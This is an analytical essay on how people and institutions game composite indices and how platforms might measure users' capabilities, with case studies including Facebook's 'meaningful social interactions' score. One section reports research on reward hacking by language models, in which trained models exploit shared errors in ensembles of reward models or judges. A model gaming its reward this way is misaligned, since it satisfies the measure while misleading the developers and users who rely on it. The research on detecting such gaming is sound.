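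Most of these results assume that the error is unrelated to the goal, which is doubtful when people cheat, because producers of poor content have the most to gain from faking. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop this assumption. When the goal and the error are normally distributed, a correlation between them changes how fast the true value rises with the score, but it still rises. If the goal has a variance of 1 and the error 0.5, raising an already high cut-off score by one point adds about 0.67 points of true value when the two are unrelated, 0.62 when their covariance is 0.3, and 0.78 when it is −0.3.

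The outcome is much worse in their heavy-tailed example, where large errors occur mainly in items of low true value, so a very high score is a sign of a bad item. In one version, raising an already high cut-off score tenfold reduces the average true value of the items that pass to about a hundredth of what it was. Surprisingly, a somewhat lighter tail makes the decline faster, because a huge error is then even stronger evidence that the item is bad. Majka and El-Mhamdi think combining several measures could be key to weakening Goodhart's law, but they leave how to combine them to future work.

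### When people divide their effort

A producer can also game an index without faking anything, by working only on what the index measures and neglecting everything else. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, developed the standard economic model of this problem. One of their examples is tying teachers' pay to their pupils' test scores, which critics feared would lead teachers to neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

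In the model, a worker divides effort between tasks, and an employer can reward only the results it can measure. When tasks compete for the worker's time, a reward for one draws effort away from the others. Leaving aside the cost of risk, and assuming that the worker still does some of both tasks, the best reward for the measured task is

value of the measured task − (value of the unmeasured task × effort lost on it for each unit gained on the measured one)

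Suppose a measured task and an unmeasured task are each worth 1 per hour to an employer, and every extra hour on the measured task takes 0.6 hours from the unmeasured one. The best reward for the measured task is then 0.4 per hour. If the unmeasured task is worth 2 per hour, the best reward is −0.2, so the employer should discourage the work it can measure. By the same reasoning, an index should underweight a dimension if pursuing it takes effort from something important that nobody can measure.

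Holmstrom and Milgrom also describe a case in which it is best to offer no bonus. A homeowner can check whether a builder finishes on time, but can't measure courtesy or attention to detail. If the job is worthless without those qualities, the homeowner should pay a fixed fee, because any bonus for speed would lead the builder to put all their effort into speed. This holds even if the builder doesn't mind risk. The result assumes that people willingly do some work without a bonus, which seems true of many people who post online. That assumption doesn't apply to software, so a recommender's nearest equivalent to a fixed fee is a fixed rule, such as showing the newest posts first.

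Their advice on designing jobs may be more useful to a platform. They conclude that an employer should give easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong incentives, and hard-to-measure tasks to another. A platform could likewise let software rank entertainment by its scores and ask editors to choose local news.

Using several measures can sometimes prevent gaming completely. Thiele (2007), in *Performance Measurement in Multi-Task Agencies*, reports an earlier result that an employer with enough suitable measures can get workers to divide their effort exactly as it wants. In his model, workers put effort into each task in proportion to how much that task raises their pay. To apply this model, suppose a news producer can work on reporting or on catchy headlines, and only reporting has real value. A unit of reporting adds 1 to clicks and 2 to readers' later ratings, while a unit of headline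 work adds 2 to clicks and 1 to ratings.

| Index | Reward for reporting | Reward for headlines | Share of effort on reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 1 | 2 | 33% |
| Ratings | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| Clicks + ratings | 3 | 3 | 50% |
| ⅔ ratings − ⅓ clicks | 1 | 0 | 100% |

The last index works because its penalty for clicks exactly cancels what headlines add to the score through ratings. But adding clicks to ratings with equal weights distorts the producer's effort more than using ratings alone. A second measure can therefore reduce or increase gaming depending on its weight, and here the right weight for clicks is negative even though reporting raises clicks.

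To get the division of effort exactly right, a company usually needs as many different measures as there are ways to spend effort. It must also know how each kind of effort affects each measure. Every new trick adds another way to spend effort, so measures that were enough last year may not be enough this year.

Evidence from workplaces fits this mixed picture. IZA World of Labor's *Multitasking at work* reviews an American programme that published some measures of nursing home quality. Quality improved on the published measures and deteriorated significantly on the rest, although the researchers could not tell whether residents were worse off overall. Adding a measure can redirect effort, as it did at an international law firm that had paid partners only for the hours they billed. A new bonus for other work led them to bill fewer hours and spend more time on activities such as training junior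 colleagues.

It is less clear that using several measures improves the final result. A distributor of heating and plumbing products began to judge the branches in one British division on 16 equally weighted measures, including customer satisfaction and staff retention. Compared with a similar division, sales rose, but so did costs, and profits did not rise overall. Profits did rise in branches with experienced managers, who seem to have understood better how to act on the measures. The distributor could check its index against profit, which was not part of the index, but a platform that puts everything it knows about welfare into its index has no separate outcome to check it against.

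### Uncertain weights

Another way to discourage gaming is to keep people uncertain about how they will be judged. In 1830, Jeremy Bentham argued that if candidates for the civil service didn't know which parts of a subject the examiners would test, they would have to learn all of it. In *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (2018), Ederer, Holden and Meyer analyse a version of this idea in which the weights are uncertain.

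In their model, a worker has two tasks and knows which is easier, but the employer doesn't. The employer wants a balance between the tasks. If workers know in advance how much weight each task has in their pay, the employer can't get both kinds of worker to do some of each, even by offering a choice of contracts. Instead, the employer can announce two possible sets of weights and toss a coin to choose between them after the work is done. A worker who has concentrated on one task then risks finding that the other pays more, so someone who dislikes risk will do some of both.

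The table applies their formulas to a case in which the harder task takes 20% more effort and only the task chosen by coin flip pays. Higher risk-aversion values mean a stronger dislike of risk.

| Worker's risk aversion | Effort on the easier task | Effort on the harder task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.23 | 0.19 |

The balance costs the employer money, because a worker who dislikes risk wants higher pay to accept it. Ederer and colleagues show that known weights are better for the employer if it knows which task the worker finds easier, if balance isn't important enough, or if the worker doesn't dislike risk enough.

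The last condition is a serious problem for a recommender. Software trained to maximise its expected score treats two equally likely sets of weights the same as their average. Of the two feeds described earlier, one scores 9 for information and 2 for control of time, and the other scores 5 for both. If a coin toss decides which score counts, the expected result is 5.5 for the first feed and 5 for the second, so the software picks the unbalanced one.

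Engineers could make the software risk-averse. If it maximised the expected square root of the score, the balanced feed would win by 2.24 to 2.21. But this means choosing a formula that favours balance, which a company can do without randomising.

Uncertainty about the weights is more promising against human producers, although it affects them unequally. If the platform draws new weights for each post, a content farm with thousands of posts faces little overall risk because its good and bad draws cancel out. Someone who spends a month on one documentary bears the full risk. Drawing one set of weights for everybody each month would expose the farm to that risk too. Producers can also infer hidden weights that stay the same for long. If the score is a simple weighted sum of ten measures, a producer who can observe the measures and the resulting scores needs only about ten suitably varied posts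 to work out the weights, or more if the scores are noisy.

The employer in the model keeps only the result of the coin toss secret, and workers know both sets of weights and the probability of each. A platform could combine this kind of secrecy with public participation by asking the public to choose a range of acceptable weights, drawing from that range at random and publishing each draw afterwards. An outside body would have to make the draw, because the company's own teams could choose convenient weights and call them random, which would undo the main protection that public weights offer.

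### Language models with several judges

Developers of language models have tested combined measures under much stronger optimisation. They often train a reward model to predict which answers people will prefer, then train the language model to score well on it. The language model may learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes, which researchers call reward hacking. An obvious defence is an ensemble, which combines the scores of several reward models.

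An early paper, *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), argued that ensembles are an effective defence, using software-generated preference labels. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preferences and reached a more qualified conclusion. For each task and model size, they built 25 reward models by fine-tuning each of five separately pretrained models five times. Pretraining is the long first stage of learning from general text, and fine-tuning is the shorter stage that teaches the model people's preferences.

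All 25 reward models had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test data, but two with different pretraining gave their highest scores to different answers, out of 16 candidates, more than half the time. Ensembles of five outperformed single reward models, and they did better when their members differed in pretraining than when they differed only in fine-tuning. Using the lowest of the five scores worked less well than using the mean, the median or a mean with a penalty for disagreement.

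The ensembles still didn't eliminate reward hacking. Models trained to summarise accurately wrote summaries that were too short, those trained for general quality wrote too much, and assistants overused stock formats. In each case, all the reward models in the ensemble shared the same error, so none of them corrected it. The less varied kind of ensemble is still used as a benchmark. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) compares its method with five reward models fine-tuned from the same small pretrained model, which is a weaker baseline than a more varied group would be.

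Using judges from different developers doesn't solve the problem either. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a language model on school mathematics problems, with the average verdict of four models as its reward. One judge was the model itself, and the other three came from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. Accuracy improved at first. With longer training, the average verdict kept rising while accuracy fell, much as happened with a single judge.

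*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) explains why larger ensembles may not help. If the reward models' errors average out, the result of training on *n* of them approaches the best achievable at a rate of 1/√*n*. If the models share a bias, the result still converges as the ensemble grows, but to the biased target.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate how much shared error reduces the value of extra judges. If the errors of *J* judges have the same variance and an average correlation of *ρ*, the ensemble is as precise as a smaller number of independent judges:

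effective number of judges = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

| Judges | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.2 | Correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 20 | 4.2 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 100 | 4.8 | 2.0 |

A hundred judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 reduce error only about as much as two independent judges. Afrin and Shihab also give an upper bound on how far the winning candidate's score exceeds its true quality, on average, when a system picks the best of many. Suppose a recommender chooses one post from 300 and each judge's error has a standard deviation of 1 point. If the errors have no heavy tails, the bound is 3.4 points with one judge, 2.6 with five judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.5, and 1.5 with five independent judges. The bound grows slowly with the number of candidates, but producers still raise it when they use AI to write and test thousands of posts.

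Disagreement between a company's measures reveals only the errors they don't share. Afrin and Shihab prove that the scores alone can't reveal a shared error, since they would look the same if the posts really were that good. The company needs an outside standard, such as a test of what readers have learned. If that standard is noisy, its errors look exactly like an error shared by all the measures. Using two outside standards solves this if their errors are unrelated, which is more likely when the standards work in different ways. A knowledge test and an interview some months later would be a better pair than two similar surveys.

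Repairing the judges after each failure may not be enough. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reviews work on models and judges that adapt to each other during training, and warns that they often end up with shared blind spots instead of removing them. A platform runs a similar risk if it retrains its quality measures on posts its ranking has already promoted.

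### Public indices under pressure

Institutions have been gaming published indices for decades, including those with several components. *U.S. News* ranks American law schools with a published formula, which in 2013 gave 40% of the weight to reputation, 25% to selectivity, 20% to graduates' employment and 15% to faculty resources. Ederer and colleagues describe a separate trick for almost every component. Schools cut their full-time intake to raise the median test score, created jobs for their own graduates to raise the employment rate, and advertised their professors' research to *U.S. News*. Because the formula was a weighted sum, a school could gain from any one trick on its own.

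England's hospital star ratings had similar problems. From 2001 to 2005, each hospital trust in the National Health Service (NHS) received between zero and three stars, based on a few key targets and a wider set of measures. Most of the key targets concerned waiting times, and manipulation centred on these. The National Audit Office reported in 2001 that nine trusts had improperly altered their waiting lists, in some cases since before the ratings began, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. The Audit Commission later spot-checked 41 trusts and found deliberate misreporting at three.

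Other hospitals met the targets without falsifying anything. They knew which week in 2003 the government would measure waiting times in emergency departments, and a British Medical Association survey found that many brought in extra staff or took other temporary measures for that week. Bristol Eye Hospital met its target for new patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which the target didn't cover. Its clinical director told a parliamentary committee that at least 25 patients had lost some of their sight as a result.

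Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood, whom Ederer and colleagues quote, responded to gaming in the NHS by recommending more randomness in assessment, even if that made it less transparent. Measuring in an unannounced week would have made the temporary staffing much less useful, but it would not have helped the eye patients, because nobody was measuring their delays.

The World Bank's *Doing Business* report was vulnerable in a different way, because one organisation controlled all of its components. It ranked 190 economies by how easy it was to run a company in each, using a simple average of ten topic scores. The Bank suspended the report in August 2020 after staff raised concerns internally about the data. Its review found improper changes affecting China in the 2018 edition and Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan in the 2020 edition. Without the changes, China would have ranked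 85th instead of 78th.

In 2021, investigators from the law firm WilmerHale reported that World Bank staff had changed China's data in the 2018 edition of Doing Business after pressure from the Bank's leadership. The changes affected the data on starting a business, legal rights in lending and paying taxes. Kristalina Georgieva, the Bank's chief executive when that edition came out, disputed the findings about her role. The Bank ended Doing Business in September 2021.

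China gained seven places from changes to three of the ten topics. The other seven topics didn't prevent this, because people who want to raise an average can alter whichever components are easiest to change. Staff who knew how the data had been handled reported the problem. This is a reason for a platform to have different organisations collect the main measures and to protect employees who report tampering.

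No aggregation rule can make up for a measure that someone can fake without effort. In the recommender example with four equally important attributes, if the system can fake the wellbeing measure without effort, every formula considered earlier, with equal weights, leaves real wellbeing at 0 and total value at 17.3.

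## Can capabilities be measured from platform data?

A capability index needs measures that are accurate as well as hard to fake, and a platform's records supply few such measures. Logs record what a user did with the options on the screen, but a capability set also includes options the user never took and options the platform never offered.

Suppose Nadia and Omar each watch 20 minutes of comedy clips every evening. The platform shows both of them a free 40-minute bookkeeping lesson, and neither opens it. Nadia has an hour free and prefers to spend the other 40 minutes on the phone with her sister. Omar would like to take the lesson, but his two jobs leave him only 20 minutes free. Their logs are identical, although only Nadia could have taken the lesson.

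A company could close part of the gap by recording everything each user saw and comparing it with the full catalogue. But platform data contains little about conversion factors such as free time and reading ability, so the obvious way to learn about them is to ask users.

### Capability questionnaires

Health economists have developed and tested several capability questionnaires. ICECAP-A, for adults in general, has one question on each of five areas: stability, attachment (love, friendship and support), autonomy, achievement and enjoyment. *Proxy responses to ICECAP-A* explains that each question has four answer levels, which the questionnaire's designers worded as "I am able to" or "I can have". Published weights turn the answers into a score from 0 to 1.

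OxCAP-MH, an Oxford questionnaire for mental health research, has 16 questions, takes about five minutes and gives a score from 0 to 100. Some questions cover things a feed could plausibly affect, such as influencing local decisions, expressing personal views and losing sleep over worry.

Most people seem able to answer such questions. Al-Janabi, Keeley and colleagues (2013), in *Can capabilities be self-reported?*, asked 34 people in the UK to think aloud as they filled in ICECAP-A. Of the 170 answers, six contained an error, and people visibly struggled with ten. The word "can" caused some of the confusion. One man thought the question about love and friendship might be asking whether he was worthy of them, so he reported how much he had instead.

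People also distinguish what they can do from what they do, though not very often. In *Do capability and functioning differ?*, Al‐Janabi (2017) asked 943 people about both. Capability and functioning were at the same level in 86% of the pairs of answers, while capability was higher in 12% and, illogically, lower in 2%. About a third of people reported a higher capability than functioning in at least one area, most often achievement. The respondents were relatives of people who had had meningitis, and three-quarters were women, so the shares may differ in other groups. If they are typical, functionings are a fair stand-in for capabilities most of the time. This is of limited help to a platform, because its logs don't record most functionings either, such as whether a user feels settled or has anyone to rely on.

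Some evidence suggests that the questionnaires measure what they should. In a survey of 418 British adults, *An investigation of the construct validity of the ICECAP-A capability measure* found that scores followed people's sense of freedom slightly more closely than measures of health and happiness did. However, scores did not differ with how deprived the local area was. People in poor areas may have had as much capability as everyone else, or they may have got used to having less. Al-Janabi and Keeley's team acknowledge that Sen's worry about adaptation also applies to self-reported capabilities. One pensioner in their interviews said that at that age there was "not much chance of taking degrees". This could reflect a lost opportunity, a lowered hope or a question that suits younger people better.

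### How noisy the answers are

Researchers test reliability by asking the same people the same questions twice. A score of 1 would mean that everyone's result was identical both times. The British figure in the table comes from *Test–Retest Reliability of Capability Measurement in the UK General Population* (Al-Janabi, Flynn and colleagues, 2014), the Dutch one from *The ICECAP-A instrument for capabilities* (Rohrbach, Dingemans and colleagues, 2021), and the Hungarian one from *Capability of well-being*. Vergunst, Jenkinson and colleagues (2017), in *Psychometric validation of a multi-dimensional capability instrument for outcome measurement*, tested the Oxford questionnaire on patients with psychosis.

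| Questionnaire | Sample | People | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICECAP-A | UK adults | 187 | 0.72 |
| ICECAP-A | Dutch adults | 208 | 0.79 |
| ICECAP-A | Hungarian adults under 65 | 62 | 0.94 |
| OxCAP-MH | UK patients | 50 | 0.86 |

These figures are respectable for research on groups, but they mean one person's score contains a lot of noise. The British sample included only people who said neither their health nor their quality of life had changed in two weeks, yet 84% of them changed at least one of their five answers.

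In the Dutch sample, the change in score from one occasion to the next had a standard deviation of 0.084. If these changes follow a bell curve, one person's score can easily move by 0.16 in either direction when nothing has happened. Real changes are much smaller. Keeley, Al-Janabi and colleagues (2015), in *A longitudinal assessment of the responsiveness of the ICECAP-A*, followed people with knee pain for six months. Average scores rose by 0.021 among those whose health-related quality of life clearly improved and fell by 0.054 among those for whom it clearly worsened.

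The Oxford questionnaire has the same problem. Vergunst and colleagues calculate that a change in one patient's score must reach about 9 points before it probably reflects more than measurement error, or 18 points on a stricter test. Each of the 16 items can contribute at most 6.25 points. So if a platform took someone from no freedom to express their views to complete freedom, and nothing else changed, the difference in their total score would be too small to distinguish from measurement error.

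The effect of a single recommendation on the score is too small to detect. Suppose that over six months a feed lowered a user's score by as much as the decline in health did in the knee pain trial, and that each of the 18,000 posts the user saw contributed equally. Each post would lower the score by 0.000003, which is 1/28,000 of the standard deviation of the noise.

Averages over many people are far more precise. If a new ranking system changed ICECAP-A scores by 0.005, about a tenth of the effect of that decline in health, a company would have an 80% chance of detecting it with about 4,400 people in each group, all answering before and after. This assumes the Dutch level of noise, and real changes in people's lives over the period would raise the number needed. Researchers also don't have to wait years between rounds. *A longitudinal study of capability-based quality of life and mental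 health* collected answers to the Oxford questionnaire three times in the first five months of Britain's lockdown. A platform could therefore use these questionnaires to compare whole ranking systems a few times a year, but not to compare posts.

### Calculating the lives a person could reach

Another approach is to calculate a person's opportunities instead of asking about them. Fayard, Mazri and Tsoukiàs (2021) argue in *Is the Capability Approach a useful tool for decision aiding* that no empirical work really fits Sen's theory, because researchers usually evaluate the life a person has and not the set of lives they could have. Their companion paper, *Capability Theory inspired tools for aiding policy design*, proposes a mathematical programme to estimate that set.

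An analyst lists the activities open to a person and rates how much each one adds to each dimension of that person's welfare. The analyst also records what the activities use up, such as time and money, and what the person has. For a combination of activities *x* and *h* dimensions of welfare, the programme is then

maximise f₁(x), f₂(x), …, fₕ(x), subject to resources used by x ≤ resources available

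Maximising several things at once usually has no single best answer, so the solution is the Pareto frontier of the results the person could achieve.

Fayard and colleagues illustrate this with Alice and Bob, who live in the same neighbourhood and work in the same place, but only Alice has a car. Closing the road to work shrinks Alice's frontier slightly and doesn't change Bob's, whereas damage to the local park removes the healthiest combinations for both. A simplified cost-benefit analysis doesn't capture this difference and values the two losses almost equally, at €3.77 and €3.75 a day.

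The same method can distinguish Nadia from Omar. Suppose the platform offers clips, a news summary and the lesson. The clips take 20 minutes and score 4 for enjoyment and 0 for learning. The news summary also takes 20 minutes, and scores 1 for enjoyment and 3 for learning. The lesson takes 40 minutes and scores 1 for enjoyment and 8 for learning. Repeating any of them on the same evening adds nothing to either score.

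| | Free time | Frontier (enjoyment, learning) |
|---|---|---|
| Omar | 20 minutes | Clips (4, 0); news (1, 3) |
| Nadia | 60 minutes | Clips and lesson (5, 8); news and lesson (2, 11) |

Nadia watches clips and then rings her sister, but this choice is missing from her frontier because the analyst left out friendship. Fayard and colleagues make the same point about someone who fasts for a political cause. Fasting looks like a mistake if the analyst counts only nutrition and health, but makes sense once political expression is included. They concede that no analyst can include every dimension that affects people's choices, so the frontier is always an approximation.

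A single recommendation can move this measure. If the platform stopped offering the lesson, Nadia's frontier would shrink at once to clips and news (5, 3). But this change is calculated from the analyst's ratings, and nobody has observed a change in Nadia's life. The method also needs many ratings. Fayard and colleagues suggest surveys that ask people how much each activity helps each dimension, on a scale from −5 to 5. Alice and Bob's small city has ten activities and two dimensions, so each would have to give 20 ratings. Fifty activities and six capabilities would take 300. A company might manage that once a year with a paid panel. It would still have to find out how much the ratings vary when the same person gives them twice, because Alice and Bob are invented and their example provides no data on this.

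### Standards and automatic labels

IEEE 7010 offers companies a ready-made procedure for assessing how AI systems affect human wellbeing. IEEE, an international engineering association, published it as a recommended practice (IEEE, 2020). It draws on existing wellbeing indices and on consultation with the people affected. Schiff and Ayesh (2020) present it as guidance for designing, buying and deploying systems, with attention to wellbeing throughout a system's life.

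The standard can help a team decide which outcomes to track and whom to consult, and the team can repeat the assessment whenever it makes a major change. Results for individual users can be no more precise than the surveys and statistics behind them. The assessment also doesn't score each post, so it wouldn't measure the effect of a single recommendation.

Labels on posts can be produced much faster. In 2021, Stray and colleagues described the usual method, in which a company defines a concept such as clickbait, pays people to label examples, and trains a classifier to recognise it. A language model can now apply a written definition with few or no labelled examples, and experimenters have used such labels to re-rank real feeds. A company could check every post for, say, practical instruction or respect for opponents within seconds of its upload.

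A measure based on post labels changes as soon as the system recommends one more instructive post. Random labeling errors are less of a worry than systematic ones. Stray and colleagues warn that classifiers for toxic language can misread posts in ways biased by race and gender, and labeling the same post repeatedly would not reveal that bias. The larger limitation is that a label describes the post and not what a particular user can do with it, so the bookkeeping lesson gets the same label for Nadia, who could take it, as for Omar, who couldn't.

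### Fast predictors of slow outcomes

The measures that most closely reflect people's real opportunities are therefore too slow and noisy for ranking posts, while the faster measures omit most of what makes an opportunity real. Platforms already face a similar problem with long-term retention, and they handle it by finding early signals that predict it. A "surrogate index" combines several such signals into one forecast. *PROXIMA* (Amudala, 2026) cites a study of 200 Netflix experiments in which forecasts from 14 days of data were 95% consistent with results after 63 days. When the forecasts supported a launch, the 63-day results also supported it 79% of the time.

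Amudala's own tests offer limited reassurance. In 80 experiments simulated from public data, the best early engagement measures led to the right launch decision 98.4% of the time on average. But launching was the right decision in all 50 advertising experiments and 29 of the 30 video experiments, so a manager who launched everything without looking at the data would have scored just as well.

Amudala also checks whether the early signal points the same way for different groups of users. In the video experiments, it pointed away from the overall long-term result in 68% of the checks, compared with 13% in advertising. This doesn't prove the signal was wrong about those groups, since some may have fared differently from the average, but it shows how much an average can hide about individual groups. The long-term outcome for the videos was itself a form of engagement, which is easier to predict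 from early engagement than a change in someone's capabilities would be.

A company could train a similar forecast on questionnaire answers, but any forecast that uses only logs must give Nadia and Omar the same score, because their data are identical. If half the users with this log have her opportunities and half have his, the most accurate prediction is the average, which is too low for her and too high for him. Collecting more of the same data won't fix this, but asking users one question about their free time might.

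Each predictor also becomes a proxy, and a ranker may have to chain several together. Suppose saving a lesson predicts finishing it, finishing it predicts a better answer in next month's survey, and that answer predicts capability a year later. If each link has a correlation of 0.6, and each step is related to later ones only through the next, saving a lesson has a correlation of about 0.22 with capability a year later.

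A surrogate index, which forecasts a long-term outcome from early signals, becomes less reliable once a platform optimises it. For example, people who save lessons may do well later mainly because they have time to study. Once the ranker rewards saves, producers will ask viewers to "save this for later", and saves will rise among people who never come back. The index assumes that a change to the system affects the long-term outcome only through the early signals, and training a ranker on those signals will favour changes that violate this assumption. The company can refit the forecast, but if the outcome takes six months to measure, the newest results will always describe the system as it was six months earlier.

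### Padding the menu

Measuring opportunity instead of behaviour lets a platform cheat in a new way, by adding options that nobody uses. For example, it could introduce forty feed settings, put them six menus deep and report that its users had become freer.

Capability theorists can reply that an option, like the tenth brand of washing powder, counts only if it is valuable and within reach. The frontier method partly applies this test, because it drops any option that is worse than an existing one in every respect. But a company that wanted to maximise opportunity would also need to turn each frontier into a number. One method Fayard and colleagues consider is measuring the area under it. The table applies this method to Omar, with additions that each take 20 minutes.

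| What the company adds | Omar's options | Area under his frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 3 |
| Fifty near-copies of the clips (3.9, 0) | 52 | 3 |
| A funny news programme (3, 3) | 3 | 9 |
| A dense tax manual (0.5, 20) | 3 | 11.5 |

The fifty near-copies add no area, as they should. But the tax manual, which Omar would never open, adds more area than the news programme he might enjoy, because measuring by area favours extreme options. Fayard and colleagues also try scoring frontiers by their distance from a target point, and find that an optimistic and a pessimistic version of the rule rank the same four frontiers differently. They worry that anyone given such a score will look at nothing else.

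The trick with the manual works only if the company supplies the ratings. If Omar rates the manual 1 for learning because he would learn almost nothing from it, the news summary beats it on both counts and the manual is no longer on his frontier. The capability theorists' reply therefore holds when users rate their own options, but this requires asking them many more questions.

Whether an option is within reach is easier to check. A company could take a random sample of users who say they want to do something, such as see posts only from friends, and record how many manage it within two minutes. Low use is not evidence that an option is out of reach, since few people ever need to block a stalker, but being able to do so matters to everyone. Lundgard (2020), in *Measuring Justice in Machine Learning*, includes public legibility and verifiability among the criteria for a measure of justice,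 and the two-minute test does well on both. An outside auditor could repeat it with unannounced tasks, so that the company couldn't improve only the menus it expected to be tested on.

### Testing a capability forecast in a ranker

To find out whether these measures can guide ranking, a platform would have to optimise a ranker for one of them, then check the result against data that wasn't used to train or run it. The platform could forecast capability from logs, post labels and one round of questionnaires, then randomly assign users to four groups in which the forecast has zero, small, medium or large weight in the ranking formula. Participants would answer ICECAP-A at the start, after six months and after a year. They would also do a few practical tasks, such as finding out what their council had decided that month. An outside body would hold the later answers so that engineers couldn't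 retrain the forecast on them.

To detect a difference of 0.005 between two groups, the study would need at least 4,400 people in each to answer both the first and the last round. If one in twenty of those invited did so, each group would need 88,000 invitations, which is easy for a large platform. The people who drop out are a bigger problem, because they may have the least free time. The researchers should telephone a random sample of them, and report results separately for people who had little spare time at the start, as Omar did.

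If answers and task results improve as the weight increases, the forecast is good enough to use in ranking, at least up to the largest weight tested. If predicted capability keeps rising while the answers level off or fall, the company should keep the weight below the level at which this begins. If the answers don't change at any weight, the task results can help explain why. Better task results would suggest that the feed expands some capabilities but ICECAP-A is too broad to detect them, while unchanged task results would be evidence against the forecast.

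## What recommenders with several objectives have shown

Nobody appears to have deployed a recommender with a capability index as its objective. Vineis and Tolomei mapped recommenders onto Sen's concepts in a 2026 paper and ended it with a research agenda, in which they acknowledge practical obstacles to building such a recommender. The nearest evidence comes from feeds that combine engagement with other signals, such as how close two users are or how civil a post is. Facebook ran a feed of this kind at full scale for years, and researchers have tested others on volunteers.

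### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018, Facebook began to rank its News Feed by a score called "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Mark Zuckerberg said he wanted to improve users' wellbeing. He cited research suggesting that interacting with each other was better for people than passively reading or watching videos, and he expected people to spend less time on Facebook. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) describes internal documents that show a second motive. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared that people would eventually stop using the site.

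Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, gives the weights at launch:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Facebook could then multiply the total by a figure for how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. A comment was significant if it contained at least five different words or parts of words. A five-word comment from a stranger therefore earned 9 points, nine times the base value of a like, whether it was an insult or a compliment.

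Facebook based these weights on a fair amount of research, although it put the first version together in little more than a month. It asked over 69,000 people in five countries what feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. They cared more about who was interacting with them than about the type of interaction, and many put a low value on having their posts reshared. Facebook also used results from experiments that gave some posts a few extra likes or comments to predict how many more posts people would write. The weights therefore reflected both what people found meaningful and the business goal of getting them to post more. That goal may help explain why a reshare with a few words added still earned 30 points.

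The change worked by the company's own measures, increasing interactions and the number of daily users. The documents are inconsistent about time spent. Tests in August 2018 showed people spending less time on the platform, but a note from November 2019 lists time spent looking at the News Feed among the increases. Users found posts from close connections more meaningful than those from distant acquaintances. But in repeated Facebook surveys in the summer of 2018, many users felt that the quality of their feeds had declined.

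Publishers quickly noticed the change. In the first half of 2018, BuzzFeed's traffic fell by 13% and Breitbart's by 46%. Facebook had partly intended this, because it wanted to show less professional content. BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, was worried about which posts still did well. He told Facebook that a list mocking white people's remarks had drawn 16,000 comments, many of them from people arguing about race, while articles on self-care and animals did poorly. His staff, he wrote, felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". Facebook's researchers looked into it that November and found that posts linking to BuzzFeed and other popular publishers got more clicks when they had more negative comments.

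Political parties also complained. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the new ranking had taken its posts from half negative to 80% negative, and Spanish parties said they felt trapped in negative campaigning. An outside analysis in a Washington Post report (reprinted in Stars and Stripes, 2021) supports only part of this. After 2018, negative posts by Polish parties were more likely to get a lot of shares, whereas a mixture had done well before. But Civic Platform, one of the two largest parties, had already turned more negative in 2015, when it lost elections, and the main page of its rival, Law and Justice, became more positive after 2018. The analysis covered only official pages, and much of the parties' fighting happens elsewhere. There is good evidence that Facebook created an incentive to be negative. It is less certain how far producers changed what they made in response,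 because much of the evidence is their own account, and they had an interest in blaming Facebook.

Facebook changed the score several times. It cut the angry reaction from 5 points to 1.5 and then, around October 2020, to zero. Users then saw less misinformation and disturbing content and were just as active, according to Nieman Lab (2021). In the same round of changes, Facebook stopped counting deleted comments and single-character comments. Poland's far-right Confederation party, whose emotional posts had done well, said a year later that it hadn't noticed much difference.

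Another fix met more resistance. The score included a term called "downstream MSI", which ranked posts higher if the software predicted that people further along a chain of reshares would comment on or share them. In spring 2020, Facebook removed the term for posts about politics and health, after tests showed that this reduced false content. According to a leaked Facebook plan, the classifier for political posts missed many of them in countries at risk of violence, so staff proposed to test removing the term there for all content. But when staff proposed a broad change, Zuckerberg said the company wouldn't launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact".

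Facebook was therefore using MSI to judge corrections to MSI. A proposal to stop rewarding angry arguments would almost certainly lower MSI, because MSI counted those arguments. An index of capabilities could have the same problem if a company rejected every correction that lowered the index.

MSI is poor evidence against a multidimensional welfare index as such, because all its components were things users did on Facebook. One heated argument could raise comments, reactions and reshares together. MSI does show that surveying tens of thousands of people about the weights gives little protection when nobody measures what the interactions are like.

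### Ranking by what users say they want

YouTube began ranking videos largely by watch time in 2012, and later added a signal from surveys that ask some viewers to rate videos they have watched from one to five stars. In a 2021 post, Cristos Goodrow, then a vice-president of engineering at YouTube, wrote that only time spent on videos with four or five stars counted as "valued watchtime". Few people answer the surveys, so YouTube trains a model to predict how other viewers would have rated what they watched. The ratings could identify videos that people watch to the end and regret. But YouTube doesn't seem to have published a trial of how viewers fared under the two objectives, so the change is evidence only that a large platform can run on predicted survey answers.

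Smitha Milli, who had worked on the anchored score for Twitter's notifications, later audited the platform's ranking of tweets with another group. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared Twitter's engagement ranking with a feed that showed the newest tweets first. The engagement ranking amplified emotionally charged tweets that were hostile to the other political side, and by their own account users did not prefer the political tweets it picked for them.

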